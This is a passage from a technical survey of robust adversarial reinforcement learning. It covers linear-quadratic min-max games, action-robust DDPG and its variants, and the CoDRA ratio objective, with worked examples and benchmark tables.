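At $k = 0.8$ the gain is 1.60. The same push holds the state at 1.25, where the protagonist's cost is about 2.56 per step and the adversary's is still 4, so constant pushing now gives the adversary a net loss. The adversary can benefit only from a nonzero starting state, and its best linear reply is a mild $w = 0.158x$. For a start at $x = 1$, this reply raises the total cost from 1.71 to 1.77.

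Both controllers steady the undisturbed system, yet only one has a finite worst case. The boundary is where the gain equals $g$, at $k \approx 0.58$. Zhang and colleagues call $K$ robustly stabilising if it stabilises the undisturbed system and if the equation for the worst-case cost,

$$P = Q + K^\top R_u K + (A - BK)^\top \tilde{P} (A - BK), \qquad \tilde{P} = P + PC(R_w - C^\top PC)^{-1}C^\top P,$$

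has a positive semidefinite solution for which $R_w - C^\top PC$ is positive definite. In the scalar case this equation is $P = 1 + k^2 + (1-k)^2\,4P/(4-P)$. At $k = 0.8$ its smaller solution is 1.77, the worst-case cost just given. At $k = 0.5$ it has no real solution. The condition is equivalent to a bound below 1 on the H-infinity norm, control theory's name for the worst-case gain, here scaled by the price of pushing.

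### How two training schedules fail

Zhang and colleagues demonstrated both failures on a single scalar system with $A = 2.7$, $B = -0.45$, $C = -0.15$, $Q = R_u = 1$ and $R_w = 2.0736$. Its equilibrium is $K = -5.50$, $L = 0.88$. From a starting state of 1, the cost of any stable pair is

$$\frac{1 + K^2 - 2.0736L^2}{1 - (2.7 + 0.45K + 0.15L)^2}.$$

The experiment began with $K = -4.6$, which multiplies an undisturbed state by 0.63 each step and so looks safe. But its scaled gain is about 1.33, so it isn't robustly stabilising. With this controller frozen, training the adversary from $L = 0$ increased $L$ until the system became unstable. As $L$ approaches 2.47, the denominator of the cost formula goes to zero while the numerator stays positive, so the cost grows without limit. A step size of $10^{-10}$ did not prevent the instability, because a smaller step only follows the same slope more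 slowly.

The second failure starts from a robustly stabilising controller, $K = -6.6$. The adversary's training converged to its best response, $L = -2.56$. Zhang and colleagues then froze the adversary and trained the protagonist, with up to 100 updates per phase. Given enough updates, $K$ moved into the unstable region as well.

With $L$ fixed at −2.56, the cost becomes $(K^2 - 12.6)/(1 - (2.316 + 0.45K)^2)$, which keeps falling as $K$ rises from −6.6 to the edge of stability at −2.92. The frozen adversary pushes in proportion to the state, and a penalty for each push is subtracted from the cost. Once $K$ rises above −3.55, this penalty exceeds the protagonist's own costs, so the protagonist lowers the total by letting the state stray further. The controller can stabilize the system alone only when $K$ is below −3.78, so by then it relies on the frozen adversary's push, and a new adversary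 could make the system unstable by doing nothing. This is an extreme case of the overfitting to one opponent that Pinto and colleagues had warned about.

Other schedules did better in simulation:

| Starting controller | Schedule | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Stable only | Adversary trained fully against the frozen protagonist | Unstable |
| Robustly stabilising | Long phases for both players | Can become unstable |
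| Robustly stabilising | Several adversary updates per protagonist update | Failed in some cases |
| Robustly stabilising | One update each, in turn | Worked well, no proof |
| Robustly stabilising | Both updated at once with equal steps | Worked well, no proof |
| Robustly stabilising | Adversary trained fully before each single protagonist update | Proven to converge |

The success of simultaneous updates surprised Zhang and colleagues, but the linear-quadratic game has damping that $xy$ lacks. At the equilibrium, the cost curves upwards in $K$ with strength proportional to $R_u + B^\top PB$ and downwards in $L$ with strength proportional to $R_w - C^\top PC$. This curvature penalises each player for moving too far, whereas $xy$ has no curvature in either variable alone. The damping explains good behaviour close to the equilibrium, but not from distant starting points.

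### One protagonist step per trained adversary

The scheme with a proof has two loops. The inner loop freezes $K$ and trains the adversary from a stabilising start ($L = 0$ suffices) until it reaches the best response $L(K)$. The outer loop then takes one natural-gradient step on $K$ with that response fixed, and the inner loop starts again.

Holding $L(K)$ fixed during the outer step still gives the correct gradient of the worst-case cost. At the best response, the cost's gradient with respect to $L$ is zero, so a small change in $L$ does not affect the cost to first order. This holds only at the current $K$, so the protagonist takes a single step before the adversary responds again. In the second failure above, the protagonist kept updating against a fixed adversary after the gradient had stopped matching that of the worst-case cost.

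Zhang and colleagues proved three things about this scheme, all for a robustly stabilising start:

- If the outer step size is at most $1/(2\lVert R_u + B^\top \tilde{P} B\rVert)$, every later controller is also robustly stabilising.
- The inner loop stays stable and converges at a linear rate, so its error shrinks by at least a constant factor per update.
- The outer loop converges to the equilibrium controller from any such start, with an error of order $1/N$ after $N$ updates.

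In the scalar example with $g = 2$, the equilibrium is $k = 0.758$. From $k = 0.8$ the largest permitted step is about 0.12, and one outer update moves $k$ to 0.760. The guaranteed rate is much slower than this, though Zhang and colleagues also describe faster rates close to the equilibrium.

An earlier nested-loop method in *Policy Optimization Provably Converges to Nash* (2019) kept the controller stabilising by projecting it back into a safe set after each update. The 2020 proof needs no projection, because a small enough step preserves robust stability. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*, Cui, Başar and Jiang later gave a related dual-loop algorithm that converges globally and tolerates disturbances to the learning process.

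To find a suitable starting point, Zhang and colleagues took an ordinary stable controller and lowered its H-infinity norm by gradient steps until the norm fell below 1, estimating each gradient from two nearby evaluations of the norm. Applied to $K = -4.6$, this repaired the first failure, and alternating single updates then converged quickly. The method assumes that the norm can be obtained for any stable controller.

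Two-timescale updates approximate the double loop with less computation. Both players update at every step, but the adversary's step size is much larger, so it stays close to its best response as the protagonist slowly moves. In the damped game $f_\tau$ with $\tau = 0.1$, the best reply to $x$ is $y = -10x$. If $y$ always plays this reply, the slope for $x$ is $-10.1x$, and a step size of 0.01 closes about 10 per cent of the remaining distance to $x = 0$ at each update. The cycle disappears because $x$ is now doing ordinary gradient ascent. Without damping, the best reply to any nonzero $x$ is infinite and the approach breaks down, just as it does at $k = 0.5$.

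### What carries over to neural networks

The starting point matters for networks too. A walking policy can look flawless when undisturbed and still have an unacceptable worst case, and pretraining it without an adversary does not rule this out. In the scalar system, such pretraining ends at $k = 0.618$, where the gain is 1.90. That is a sound starting point for $g = 2$ but not for $g = 1.8$, where the adversary is penalized less for pushing. Pretraining therefore helps only if the adversary's strength suits the pretrained policy.

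Long phases against one frozen adversary are also risky for neural networks. The double loop addresses this risk but requires much more simulation. If its inner loop takes 100 updates with fresh data, each protagonist update needs 101 batches, compared with two for RARL with equal phases.

The instability doesn't carry over literally to RARL, which caps the adversary's force. In the scalar system at $k = 0.5$, starting from zero, pushes of at most 1 can never move the state more than 2 from zero. Simulated episodes also end after a fixed time or a fall, so returns stay finite. The nearest equivalent is a protagonist that spends much of its training on the ground. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) plots the states of a simulated walker from 50,000 randomly chosen training steps. Under an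 unrestricted adversary, many of these states had a low torso, poor balance and almost no forward speed, and the walker learns little from them. The paper cites the linear-quadratic result as evidence of instability, but its learner also relies on critics, which can go wrong in ways that the linear model leaves out.

The guarantees don't carry over to neural networks either. They depend on exact gradients, a fully observed state, an inner loop that can find a best response, and the fact that every stationary point is an equilibrium. None of this is assured when the controller and adversary are both neural networks, and nobody can check a network's robust stability by solving a small matrix equation. Reviewers for NeurIPS, which published the paper, also pointed out that globally linear systems are rare in practice, and one asked why a designer who knows the matrices would not use classical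 robust control.

*Solving Min-Max Optimization with Hidden Structure via Gradient Descent Ascent* (2021) goes slightly beyond linear policies. Its players' parameters pass through sigmoid functions before entering a game such as rock-paper-scissors. Plain gradient updates cycle there too, but a small damping term leads them to an approximate equilibrium. Damping can therefore still work with some nonlinearity, although a sigmoid applied to each parameter is far simpler than a deep network.

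### Convergence with learned critics

The policy gradients above used the exact cost matrix $P$. A practical learner estimates values with a critic, which has to keep up with two changing policies. *Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games* (Donmez, Arslantas and Sayin, 2026) proved convergence for one such scheme in discounted two-player zero-sum Markov games. Each player observes the state and its own reward, but doesn't see the opponent's actions or know the rules of the game.

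Each player keeps two critics. The fast critic estimates the value of each of the player's own actions against the opponent's current behaviour. The policy then moves part of the way towards the action with the highest estimate, and the slow critic updates its estimate of each state's long-term value. The three step sizes shrink at different rates, so the fast critic has time to catch up with the policy, and the policy with the slow critic. The fast critic also divides each correction by the probability of the action taken, so rare actions get larger corrections and the estimates for all actions update at the same average rate.

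The proof covers finite sets of states and actions, with a separate table entry for each, and it requires constant exploration. With an exploration rate of 0.1 and two actions, the policy approaches a 95 per cent probability of playing the better action. The players reach only an approximate equilibrium, with an error proportional to the exploration rate. The scheme does not use neural networks, continuous forces or a replay buffer, so the theorem does not cover the off-policy methods that train adversaries for simulated robots.

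## One critic for both players: action-robust DDPG

RARL needs a lot of simulation because it discards every batch after one update. Action-robust DDPG (Tessler et al., 2019) instead keeps transitions in a replay buffer, reuses them many times, and trains both players through a single critic.

One critic is enough because both players' actions are motor commands and the environment receives only one executed action, $c$. In the replacement game, $c$ is the adversary's action $b$ with probability $\alpha$ and the protagonist's action $a$ otherwise. In the mixing game, $c$ is $(1-\alpha)a + \alpha b$.

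In Hopper with $\alpha = 0.1$ and motor commands between −1 and 1, an adversary that replaces the agent's actions has full control of the motors for one step in ten on average. An adversary that mixes its actions with the agent's acts at every step but can change each command by at most 0.2, for example from 1 to 0.8. The designer sets only $\alpha$ and doesn't have to list the masses or friction values the robot might meet, but the protection covers only disturbances that resemble altered motor commands.

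### Why replacement is easier to solve

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty*, give the equation for the best worst-case value in the replacement game:

$$V^*(s) = (1-\alpha)\max_a Q^*(s,a) + \alpha \min_b Q^*(s,b).$$

The maximum and the minimum are separate, so each player can choose its action independently. When the actions are mixed, the same $Q^*$ term depends on both, so the players have to solve a small game in every state.

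Tessler and colleagues proved that a simple scheme converges for the replacement game when values are exact. In each round, the protagonist trains fully against a fixed adversary, and then the adversary's policy moves a fraction $\eta$ of the way towards its best one-step reply. Each round multiplies the error in the value by at most $1 - \eta + \gamma\eta$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, this factor is 0.9 for a full step ($\eta = 1$) and 0.99 for $\eta = 0.1$.

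This reverses the double loop that Zhang and colleagues analysed, where the adversary trains fully before each protagonist step. Either order works in the replacement game, because who moves first makes no difference there. The order of moves can matter in the mixing game, and Tessler and colleagues describe their algorithm for that game as a heuristic. They have no convergence guarantee for either game with neural networks.

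### What the algorithm stores and updates

Both players are deterministic networks, $\pi$ and $\nu$, that read the state. At each time step, the algorithm does the following:

1. Compute $a = \pi(s)$ and $b = \nu(s)$, and form $c$ by replacement or mixing.
2. Add exploration noise to get $\tilde c$, execute it, and observe the reward $r$ and next state $s'$.
3. Store $(s, \tilde c, r, s')$ in the replay buffer.
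4. Repeat $N$ times: draw a batch, then update the protagonist and the critic.
5. Draw another batch and update the adversary once.
6. Move the target networks slightly towards the current ones.

The table shows what each update tries to change. A superscript minus marks a target network.

| Network | Replacement game | Mixing game |
|---|---|---|
| Protagonist | Raise $(1-\alpha)\,Q(s, \pi(s))$ | Raise $Q(s, (1-\alpha)\pi(s) + \alpha\nu(s))$ |
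| Adversary | Lower $\alpha\, Q(s, \nu(s))$ | Lower $Q(s, (1-\alpha)\pi(s) + \alpha\nu(s))$ |
| Critic | Reduce $(y - Q(s,\tilde c))^2$ | Reduce $(y - Q(s,\tilde c))^2$ |

The critic's target $y$ has to account for both players' next actions. Under replacement it is a weighted average of two estimates,

$$y = r + \gamma\left[(1-\alpha)\,Q^-(s', \pi^-(s')) + \alpha\, Q^-(s', \nu^-(s'))\right],$$

and under mixing it is a single estimate at the blended action,

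$$y = r + \gamma\, Q^-\big(s', (1-\alpha)\pi^-(s') + \alpha\nu^-(s')\big).$$

For example, let $r = 1$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, and suppose the critic gives 10 for the protagonist's next action and 2 for the adversary's. Weighting these values by $1 - \alpha$ and $\alpha$ gives $0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 2 = 9.2$, so the replacement target is $1 + 0.9 \times 9.2 = 9.28$. Ordinary DDPG would use only the protagonist's value, which gives a target of $1 + 0.9 \times 10 = 10$.

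Gradients for both players pass through the critic, but each optimiser updates only its own network. The critic is trained only to reduce its temporal-difference error. It estimates the return of the current pair of players, so its estimate is a worst case only if the adversary is playing its best response.

The buffer omits which player chose the action, since in both games the reward and next state depend only on the state and the executed action. A transition from an early, weak adversary therefore remains a valid example of the effect of $\tilde c$ in $s$. The next actions in the target come from recent copies of both players, so the one-step target needs no importance ratio, unlike the target of a critic that takes only one player's action as input. RARL's pushes on Hopper's foot would not fit this scheme, because no motor command is equivalent to such a push. The buffer would have to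 store $a$ and $b$ separately, and the critic would need both as inputs.

Old data can still waste some of the critic's training, because the buffer contains states that earlier versions of the players visited and the current pair may rarely reach.

### Two gradients from one slope

In the mixing game, both players' gradients follow from the chain rule. Let $\theta$ be the protagonist's weights and $\phi$ the adversary's. The value of a state is $V(s) = Q(s, c)$ with $c = (1-\alpha)\pi_\theta(s) + \alpha\nu_\phi(s)$. Changing $\theta$ alters the action taken now and the actions taken later, so

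$$\nabla_\theta V(s) = (1-\alpha)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(s)\,\nabla_c Q(s,c) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta V(s')\right].$$

The last term has the same form one step later. Expanding it again and again gives a sum over all the states that the pair visits, with later states discounted. Write $\mathbb{E}$ for the average with these weights, up to a constant factor. Then

$$\nabla_\theta J = (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(s)\,\nabla_c Q(s,c)\right],$$

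$$\nabla_\phi J = \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\phi \nu_\phi(s)\,\nabla_c Q(s,c)\right].$$

The protagonist ascends its gradient and the adversary descends its own. Both gradients contain the critic's slope at the executed action, $\nabla_c Q$. In practice, the algorithm averages over states from the replay buffer instead of states that the current policies visit. The gradients in the replacement game have the same form, except that each player uses the critic's slope at its own action.

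A single state with one motor shows the effect. Let the critic be $Q(c) = -(c - 0.5)^2$, which is highest at $c = 0.5$, and let $\alpha = 0.1$, $a = 0.2$ and $b = -1$. The executed action is $0.9 \times 0.2 - 0.1 = 0.08$, where the slope is $-2(0.08 - 0.5) = 0.84$. The protagonist's scaled slope is $0.9 \times 0.84 = 0.756$, so it raises $a$. The adversary's is $0.1 \times 0.84 = 0.084$, so it would lower $b$, but $b$ is already at its lower limit.

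If $b$ stays at −1, the protagonist's best action solves $0.9a - 0.1 = 0.5$, which gives $a = 0.667$. The slope of $Q$ is then zero for both players, so neither moves, even though $b = -1$ is now the adversary's worst choice. Switching to $b = 1$ would shift the executed action to 0.7 and lower $Q$ from 0 to −0.04. The protagonist's best worst-case action is 0.556, which guarantees a $Q$ of at least −0.01 whatever the adversary does.

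The adversary is weak even when it has room to move. If both players take a gradient step of size $\eta$ on a shared slope $g$, the executed action changes by

$$\eta\left[(1-\alpha)^2 - \alpha^2\right]g = \eta\,(1 - 2\alpha)\,g.$$

At $\alpha = 0.1$, the executed action still moves towards higher critic values at 80 per cent of its speed without an adversary ($\alpha = 0$). Adam, an optimiser that rescales gradients by their recent size, would largely cancel the factors 0.9 and 0.1 in the two gradients, but the executed action would still move in the same direction because the adversary's command has only a tenth of the weight in the mixture. This calculation assumes each state's action can change independently, whereas in a network a change for one state also affects others.

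The adversary has a more lasting effect when the protagonist is already using a motor at full power and cannot compensate. The executed command is then weaker than the robot needs. The critic assigns such states a lower value, and the protagonist can learn to avoid them several steps in advance.

### Many updates from each transition

Each time step adds one transition to the buffer and triggers $N + 1$ batches. With batches of $B$ transitions, the algorithm draws each stored transition $(N+1)B$ times on average. If $B$ is 64 and $N$ is 10, that is 704 draws, of which 640 train the protagonist and critic and 64 train the adversary. If $N$ is 1, the average is 128 draws. The buffer's size does not affect this average, because each transition in a larger buffer is less likely to be drawn at each step but stays longer. OpenAI's *Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient*, a guide to the algorithm,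 recommends a buffer large enough to hold a wide range of experience. With two learners, a larger buffer also holds data from more outdated pairs of players.

Heavy reuse of stored transitions gives both players more opportunity to exploit errors in the critic. Training moves the protagonist toward actions with high estimates, including overestimates, and, under replacement, moves the adversary toward actions with low estimates, including underestimates. Drawing the same transitions again may not correct either error, because the buffer may contain no similar action. The program must then execute such an action to provide the data for a correction. At $\alpha = 0.1$, it executes the adversary's action on only a tenth of the steps, so underestimates can last longer than overestimates.

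Under mixing, an error in the critic's slope misleads both players at once. Suppose the critic learns $Q(c) = -c^2$, which wrongly peaks at 0. At $c = 0.08$ its slope is −0.16, but the true slope is 0.84. The protagonist then lowers its command, away from the true optimum, and the adversary raises its own, which helps the robot.

Liu and colleagues deal with such errors in small tasks where a table holds every value. They keep two estimates of each action's value, one deliberately too high and the other too low. The protagonist plans with the high estimate and the adversary with the low one. The true value lies between them with high probability, so the gap limits how far the learned policy can be from the best one. The number of episodes needed grows no faster than for an ordinary task, apart from logarithmic factors. Action-robust DDPG uses one critic for both players and has no such limit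 on its error.

### Ablations on Hopper

Tessler and colleagues tuned their method on Hopper, trying $\alpha$ values of 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2, and 2, 5, 10 or 20 protagonist updates per adversary update. For exploration, they used no noise, slowly varying noise added to the action (Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise), or noise added to the network's weights (parameter noise). They trained five times with each setting and evaluated each final policy over 100 episodes without an adversary, on robots with masses that had not occurred in training. The baseline was ordinary DDPG with parameter noise.

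In the replacement game, $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 0.15 worked best, and performance fell on both sides of that range. The mixing game showed no clear pattern. Its results were often competitive, but small changes to the settings could alter them radically. Tessler and colleagues chose these settings for the remaining tests:

| | Replacement | Mixing |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha$ | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Protagonist updates per adversary update | 10 | 1 |
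| Exploration noise | Parameter noise | Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise |

The four values listed for the ablation do not include a 1:1 mixing ratio. The ablation also does not isolate the update ratio, because in the published pseudocode, raising $N$ from 2 to 20 gives the protagonist and critic ten times as many updates per simulated step. A better result at a high ratio could therefore come from a slower adversary or from more training.

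The replacement game beat the baseline on Hopper even without exploration noise. The adversary's occasional actions seem to have provided enough variety by themselves.

### Who should act during training

Tessler and colleagues also tested whether the adversary has to act in the simulator. They let the protagonist act alone while collecting data, but kept the adversary in the critic's target and in the policy updates. Most of the improvement remained in the mixing game, but in the replacement game the improvement required the adversary to act as well.

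The distance between the actions may explain the difference. At $\alpha = 0.1$, a mixed command is within 0.2 of the protagonist's own, so exploration noise already produces similar actions. When the adversary's command replaces the protagonist's entirely, it may be far from anything in the buffer, and the critic then has to extrapolate its value.

A further experiment reversed the update ratio, giving the adversary several updates for each protagonist update. Performance fell. In theory, this change should hurt performance under mixing but make no difference under replacement. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the protagonist may have received too few updates, since the total number of steps was the same, or that a stronger adversary led training to a poor solution sooner. Giving the adversary more updates than the protagonist also failed in some of Zhang and colleagues' linear problems,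 but there the cause was an unstable system.

### Results on other tasks

Tessler and colleagues used the settings from Hopper to train policies on other MuJoCo tasks. They tested these policies with changed masses and with random actions that sometimes replaced the chosen ones. Policies trained in either game outperformed ordinary DDPG on most tasks, even without any disturbance. Training with replacement worked better than training with mixing on Hopper, but not on every task. On InvertedPendulum, replacement training did worse than ordinary DDPG, perhaps because the settings did not suit the task or because the adversary was too strong for the protagonist to balance the pole. The paper presents these results in graphs, without a table of returns, and none of the tests trained a new adversary against the finished policy.

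A later comparison provides numbers and is much less favourable. Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, ran both games as baselines for their method, OA-TD3. Instead of an adversary network, OA-TD3 uses an extra critic that estimates the return under the worst small change to each action. The program searches for that change by gradient descent on the critic's estimate. An ordinary critic trains alongside the extra one, and the protagonist learns from a weighted combination of the two.

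For the strongest attack, Nie and colleagues trained a new worst-case critic for each finished policy and disturbed every action in the direction this critic rated lowest. This resembles the retrained-adversary test but uses a critic instead of an adversary network. The table gives average returns, and the column for the action-robust games shows the higher of the two games' results.

| Task | Test | TD3 | Action-robust games | OA-TD3 |
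|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Undisturbed | 3155 | 2865 | 3618 |
| Hopper | Strongest attack | 621 | 806 | 914 |
| Walker2d | Undisturbed | 3953 | 2616 | 4725 |
| Walker2d | Strongest attack | 740 | 1070 | 1172 |
| Ant | Undisturbed | 5548 | 705 | 6228 |
| Ant | Strongest attack | 719 | 56 | 2853 |
| HalfCheetah | Undisturbed | 9745 | 1461 | 12088 |
| HalfCheetah | Strongest attack | 2941 | 676 | 3228 |

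The action-robust games had somewhat lower undisturbed return but better protection on Hopper and Walker2d, while on Ant and HalfCheetah they lost more than 80 per cent of the undisturbed return and were also worse than TD3 under attack. The loss is smallest on Hopper, possibly because Tessler and colleagues chose their settings on that task. If the baselines ran on DDPG, as in the original work, TD3's second critic and smoother targets would also account for part of the gap. The attack favours OA-TD3, which trains against the same kind of disturbance. Even so, the results on Ant and HalfCheetah cast doubt on the claim that action-robust training generally improves undisturbed performance.

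### EAR-DDPG: checking the corners

The mixing game appeared to need a 1:1 update ratio, which makes training slow. *Accelerating Action-Robust Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient via Parallel Optimization* (Kim and Shibuya, 2026) introduced EAR-DDPG, which replaces the adversary network with a search over only the most extreme commands. If each of $n$ motors accepts a command between $-B$ and $B$, the permitted actions form a box with $2^n$ corners. Hopper has three motors, so its box has eight corners. For each state, EAR-DDPG computes the protagonist's action $a$, evaluates the critic at $(1-\alpha)a + \alpha b$ for every corner $b$ in parallel, and picks the corner with the lowest estimate.

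In the one-motor example, this search would not get stuck at $a = 0.667$. It would compare $b = -1$, where $Q = 0$, with $b = 1$, where $Q = -0.04$, and choose $b = 1$. The slope at the new executed action is −0.4, so the protagonist would lower its command towards 0.556. The search also adapts to the protagonist immediately, whereas an adversary network takes many updates. But it still depends on the critic, and picking the lowest of several estimates favours any corner whose value the critic underestimates.

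The argument for checking only corners starts from a local approximation. If the adversary changes its command by $\Delta$, the critic's estimate becomes approximately

$$Q(s,c) + \alpha\, g^\top \Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha^2\, \Delta^\top H \Delta,$$

where $g$ is the critic's slope and $H$ its curvature. When $\alpha$ is small and the slope is not zero, the linear term dominates, and a linear function on a box always has a lowest point at a corner. When the executed action is at a peak of the critic, the slope is zero and the curvature decides. Kim and Shibuya treat the function as convex in this case, but a convex function such as $c^2$ can have its lowest point inside the box. The conclusion holds because a function curves downwards around a peak, which makes it concave, and a concave function on a box does have a lowest point at a corner. Where the critic curves upwards and is almost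 flat, the search can miss the worst action.

Kim and Shibuya tested the method on Hopper with $\alpha = 0.1$ and body masses between 0.1 and 2.1 times the normal value. Training took the following time per 1,000 steps:

| Method | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Action-robust DDPG, 10:1 | 3.67 |
| Action-robust DDPG, 1:1 | 6.54 |
| EAR-DDPG | 3.69 |

EAR-DDPG took 44 per cent less time than the 1:1 schedule and was nearly as robust to changes in mass. It was no faster than the 10:1 schedule, which, in Kim and Shibuya's view, saves time but reduces robustness.

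These timings do not match the 2019 pseudocode, in which a 10:1 ratio means 11 batches per time step and a 1:1 ratio means two. They would match a program that updates the protagonist once per step and, at 10:1, the adversary once every ten steps. In that case, an adversary update takes about 3.2 milliseconds and the corner search about 0.3.

The saving may not carry over to robots with more motors, because each additional motor doubles the number of corners. HalfCheetah has six motors and 64 corners, Ant has eight and 256, and the simulated Humanoid has 17 and 131,072. Kim and Shibuya report results only for Hopper, show robustness only as heatmaps, and do not test the policies against a newly trained adversary. The downhill search in OA-TD3 avoids this doubling, but it needs several critic evaluations one after another and can stop at a point that is not the worst.

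## Limiting the adversary through its own gradient: CoDRA

In every scheme described so far, the designer limits the adversary with a number chosen before training. RARL has a maximum force, action-robust DDPG has $\alpha$, and the linear-quadratic game has a penalty for each push. CoDRA (cost-to-disturbance ratio adversarial training), a 2026 method built on DDPG, keeps a maximum force but also trains the adversary to balance the damage from a push against its size. The relative weight of the two changes during training.

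### From a price to a ratio

Earlier methods charged the adversary explicitly. *H∞ Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Robust Stability Guarantee* (2019) subtracts $\eta^2$ times the size of the push from the adversary's reward. Lee and Lee (2025), in *Robust Deterministic Policy Gradient for Disturbance Attenuation*, put a similar charge into the cost that both players share,

$$c - \eta^2 \lVert w \rVert^2,$$

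where $c$ is the protagonist's own cost, $w$ is the push and $\lVert w \rVert^2$ is the sum of its squared components. The protagonist minimises the accumulated total and the adversary maximises it. During training, $\eta$ rises while the estimated total is positive and falls while it is negative. If it settles, it does so where the total is zero, and there $\eta^2$ equals the accumulated cost divided by the accumulated squared disturbance.

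CoDRA, the successor to this method, makes that ratio the objective. Let

$$J_1 = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k \gamma^k c_k\Big], \qquad J_2 = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k \gamma^k \lVert w_k \rVert^2\Big].$$

The protagonist tries to lower $J_1/J_2$ and the adversary tries to raise it. Taking the logarithm turns the ratio into a difference, $\log J_1 - \log J_2$, without changing which policies are best. Since the gradient of $\log J$ is $\nabla J / J$, the adversary, with weights $\phi$, climbs

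$$\frac{\nabla_\phi J_1}{J_1} - \frac{\nabla_\phi J_2}{J_2}.$$

Each term is a proportional change, so the adversary benefits from a larger push only if the cost grows by a larger percentage than the squared disturbance. If the adversary makes every push 10 per cent harder, the squared disturbance rises by 21 per cent. The adversary then loses if the cost rises from 2 to 2.3 (15 per cent) and gains if it rises from 2 to 2.6 (30 per cent). RARL's adversary would push harder in both cases.

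The protagonist, with weights $\theta$, descends only

$$\frac{\nabla_\theta J_1}{J_1}.$$

This is the ordinary direction for reducing cost, with the step divided by $J_1$. The division has little effect in practice because CoDRA's experiments used the Adam optimiser, which largely cancels a common scale factor. But Adam cannot cancel the relative weight of the adversary's two terms.

Taking $1/J_1$ out of the adversary's gradient shows the link to the explicit penalty:

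$$\frac{1}{J_1}\left[\nabla_\phi J_1 - \frac{J_1}{J_2}\,\nabla_\phi J_2\right].$$

In effect, CoDRA penalizes the adversary by $J_1/J_2$ for each unit of squared disturbance, the same penalty to which the 2025 method would converge. CoDRA recomputes this penalty from each batch, so there is no $\eta$ to tune.

The methods differ more in how they train the protagonist. In the 2025 method, the charge is part of the shared critic, so the protagonist gets credit whenever the adversary pushes hard. The same credit destabilised Zhang and colleagues' linear system. CoDRA's protagonist has no such incentive because its gradient contains only its own costs. The pseudocode from Lee and Lee stores the cost in the buffer with the charge already subtracted, so old transitions carry an outdated $\eta$, whereas CoDRA stores the plain cost and the push.

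A ratio, however, can reward the adversary for pushing weakly. Suppose scaling the pushes by $m$ gives a cost of $J_1 = c_0 + km^2$ and a squared disturbance of $J_2 = m^2$, where $c_0$ is the cost with no push. The ratio $J_1/J_2$ is then $k + c_0/m^2$, which rises as the pushes get weaker, so an adversary that maximised it exactly would shrink its pushes towards zero. It gains from pushing harder only where the cost climbs faster than the square of the force, for instance where a slightly stronger push makes the robot fall.

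### Four networks and two constants

CoDRA trains two policies, $\pi$ for the protagonist and $\nu$ for the adversary, and two critics. $Q_1(s, a, w)$ estimates the discounted cost to come, and $Q_2(s, w)$ the discounted squared disturbance to come. Their targets are

$$y_1 = c + \gamma\, Q_1^-\big(s', \pi^-(s'), \nu^-(s')\big),$$

$$y_2 = \lVert w \rVert^2 + \gamma\, Q_2^-\big(s', \nu^-(s')\big),$$

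where a superscript minus again marks a target network. If the episode ends at $s'$, only the first term of each target remains.

Both policies use one loss, with opposite signs:

$$L = \text{mean}\left[\frac{Q_1(s, \pi(s), \nu(s))}{|M_1| + \varepsilon} - \frac{Q_2(s, \nu(s))}{|M_2| + \varepsilon}\right].$$

$M_1$ and $M_2$ are the averages of the two critics over the current batch, and the positive constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero.

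| Network | What the update does | What it treats as constant |
|---|---|---|
| Cost critic $Q_1$ | Reduces $(y_1 - Q_1(s,a,w))^2$ | The target $y_1$ |
| Disturbance critic $Q_2$ | Reduces $(y_2 - Q_2(s,w))^2$ | The target $y_2$ |
| Protagonist $\pi$ | Lowers $L$, through $Q_1$ only | $M_1$, both critics and the adversary |
| Adversary $\nu$ | Raises $L$, through $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ | $M_1$, $M_2$, both critics and the protagonist |

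The stop-gradient on $M_1$ and $M_2$ is essential. Ignoring $\varepsilon$, the batch average of $Q_1/M_1$ is 1 for any policies when the costs are positive. If gradients also passed through $M_1$, the change in the denominator would therefore cancel the change in the numerator, and neither policy would learn. With $M_1$ held constant, the gradient of this batch average is the gradient of the average cost, divided by the average cost. This equals the gradient of the logarithm of the average cost.

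The constant $\varepsilon$, added for numerical stability, can also determine whether the adversary's small pushes grow or shrink. In the example with $c_0 + km^2$, the gradient now increases the push if $(k-1)\varepsilon$ exceeds $c_0$ and decreases it otherwise.

### One transition through the updates

At each time step, both policies act with exploration noise, and the program stores the transition $(s, a, w, c, s')$ and draws a batch of 128 transitions to update all four networks. In the simpler of the two test tasks, a pole hinged on a cart, the cost $c$ is the squared angle of the pole, plus 0.1 times the squared position of the cart, plus 0.001 times the squared motor command. For example, a stored transition with an angle of 0.1 radians, a position of 0.5 and a command of 1 has a cost of $0.01 + 0.025 + 0.001 = 0.036$. The stored push $w$ in this example is 2, so its square is 4.

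1. **Cost critic.** Suppose the target networks predict a further cost of 1.5 from $s'$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the target is $0.036 + 0.99 \times 1.5 = 1.521$, and $Q_1(s, a, w)$ moves towards it.
2. **Disturbance critic.** Suppose they predict a further squared disturbance of 200. The target is $4 + 0.99 \times 200 = 202$, and $Q_2(s, w)$ moves towards it.
3. **Protagonist.** The stored action and push now drop out, and the current policies choose new ones for $s$. Suppose $M_1 = 2$ and a larger motor command would lower $Q_1$ at a rate of 0.2. The rescaled slope is $-0.2/2 = -0.1$, so the protagonist raises its command.
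4. **Adversary.** Suppose $M_2 = 200$, and a larger push would raise $Q_1$ at a rate of 0.05 and $Q_2$ at a rate of 4. The net slope is $0.05/2 - 4/200 = 0.005$, so the adversary pushes slightly harder. Had the rate for $Q_1$ been 0.03, the net slope would have been −0.005 and it would have eased off.
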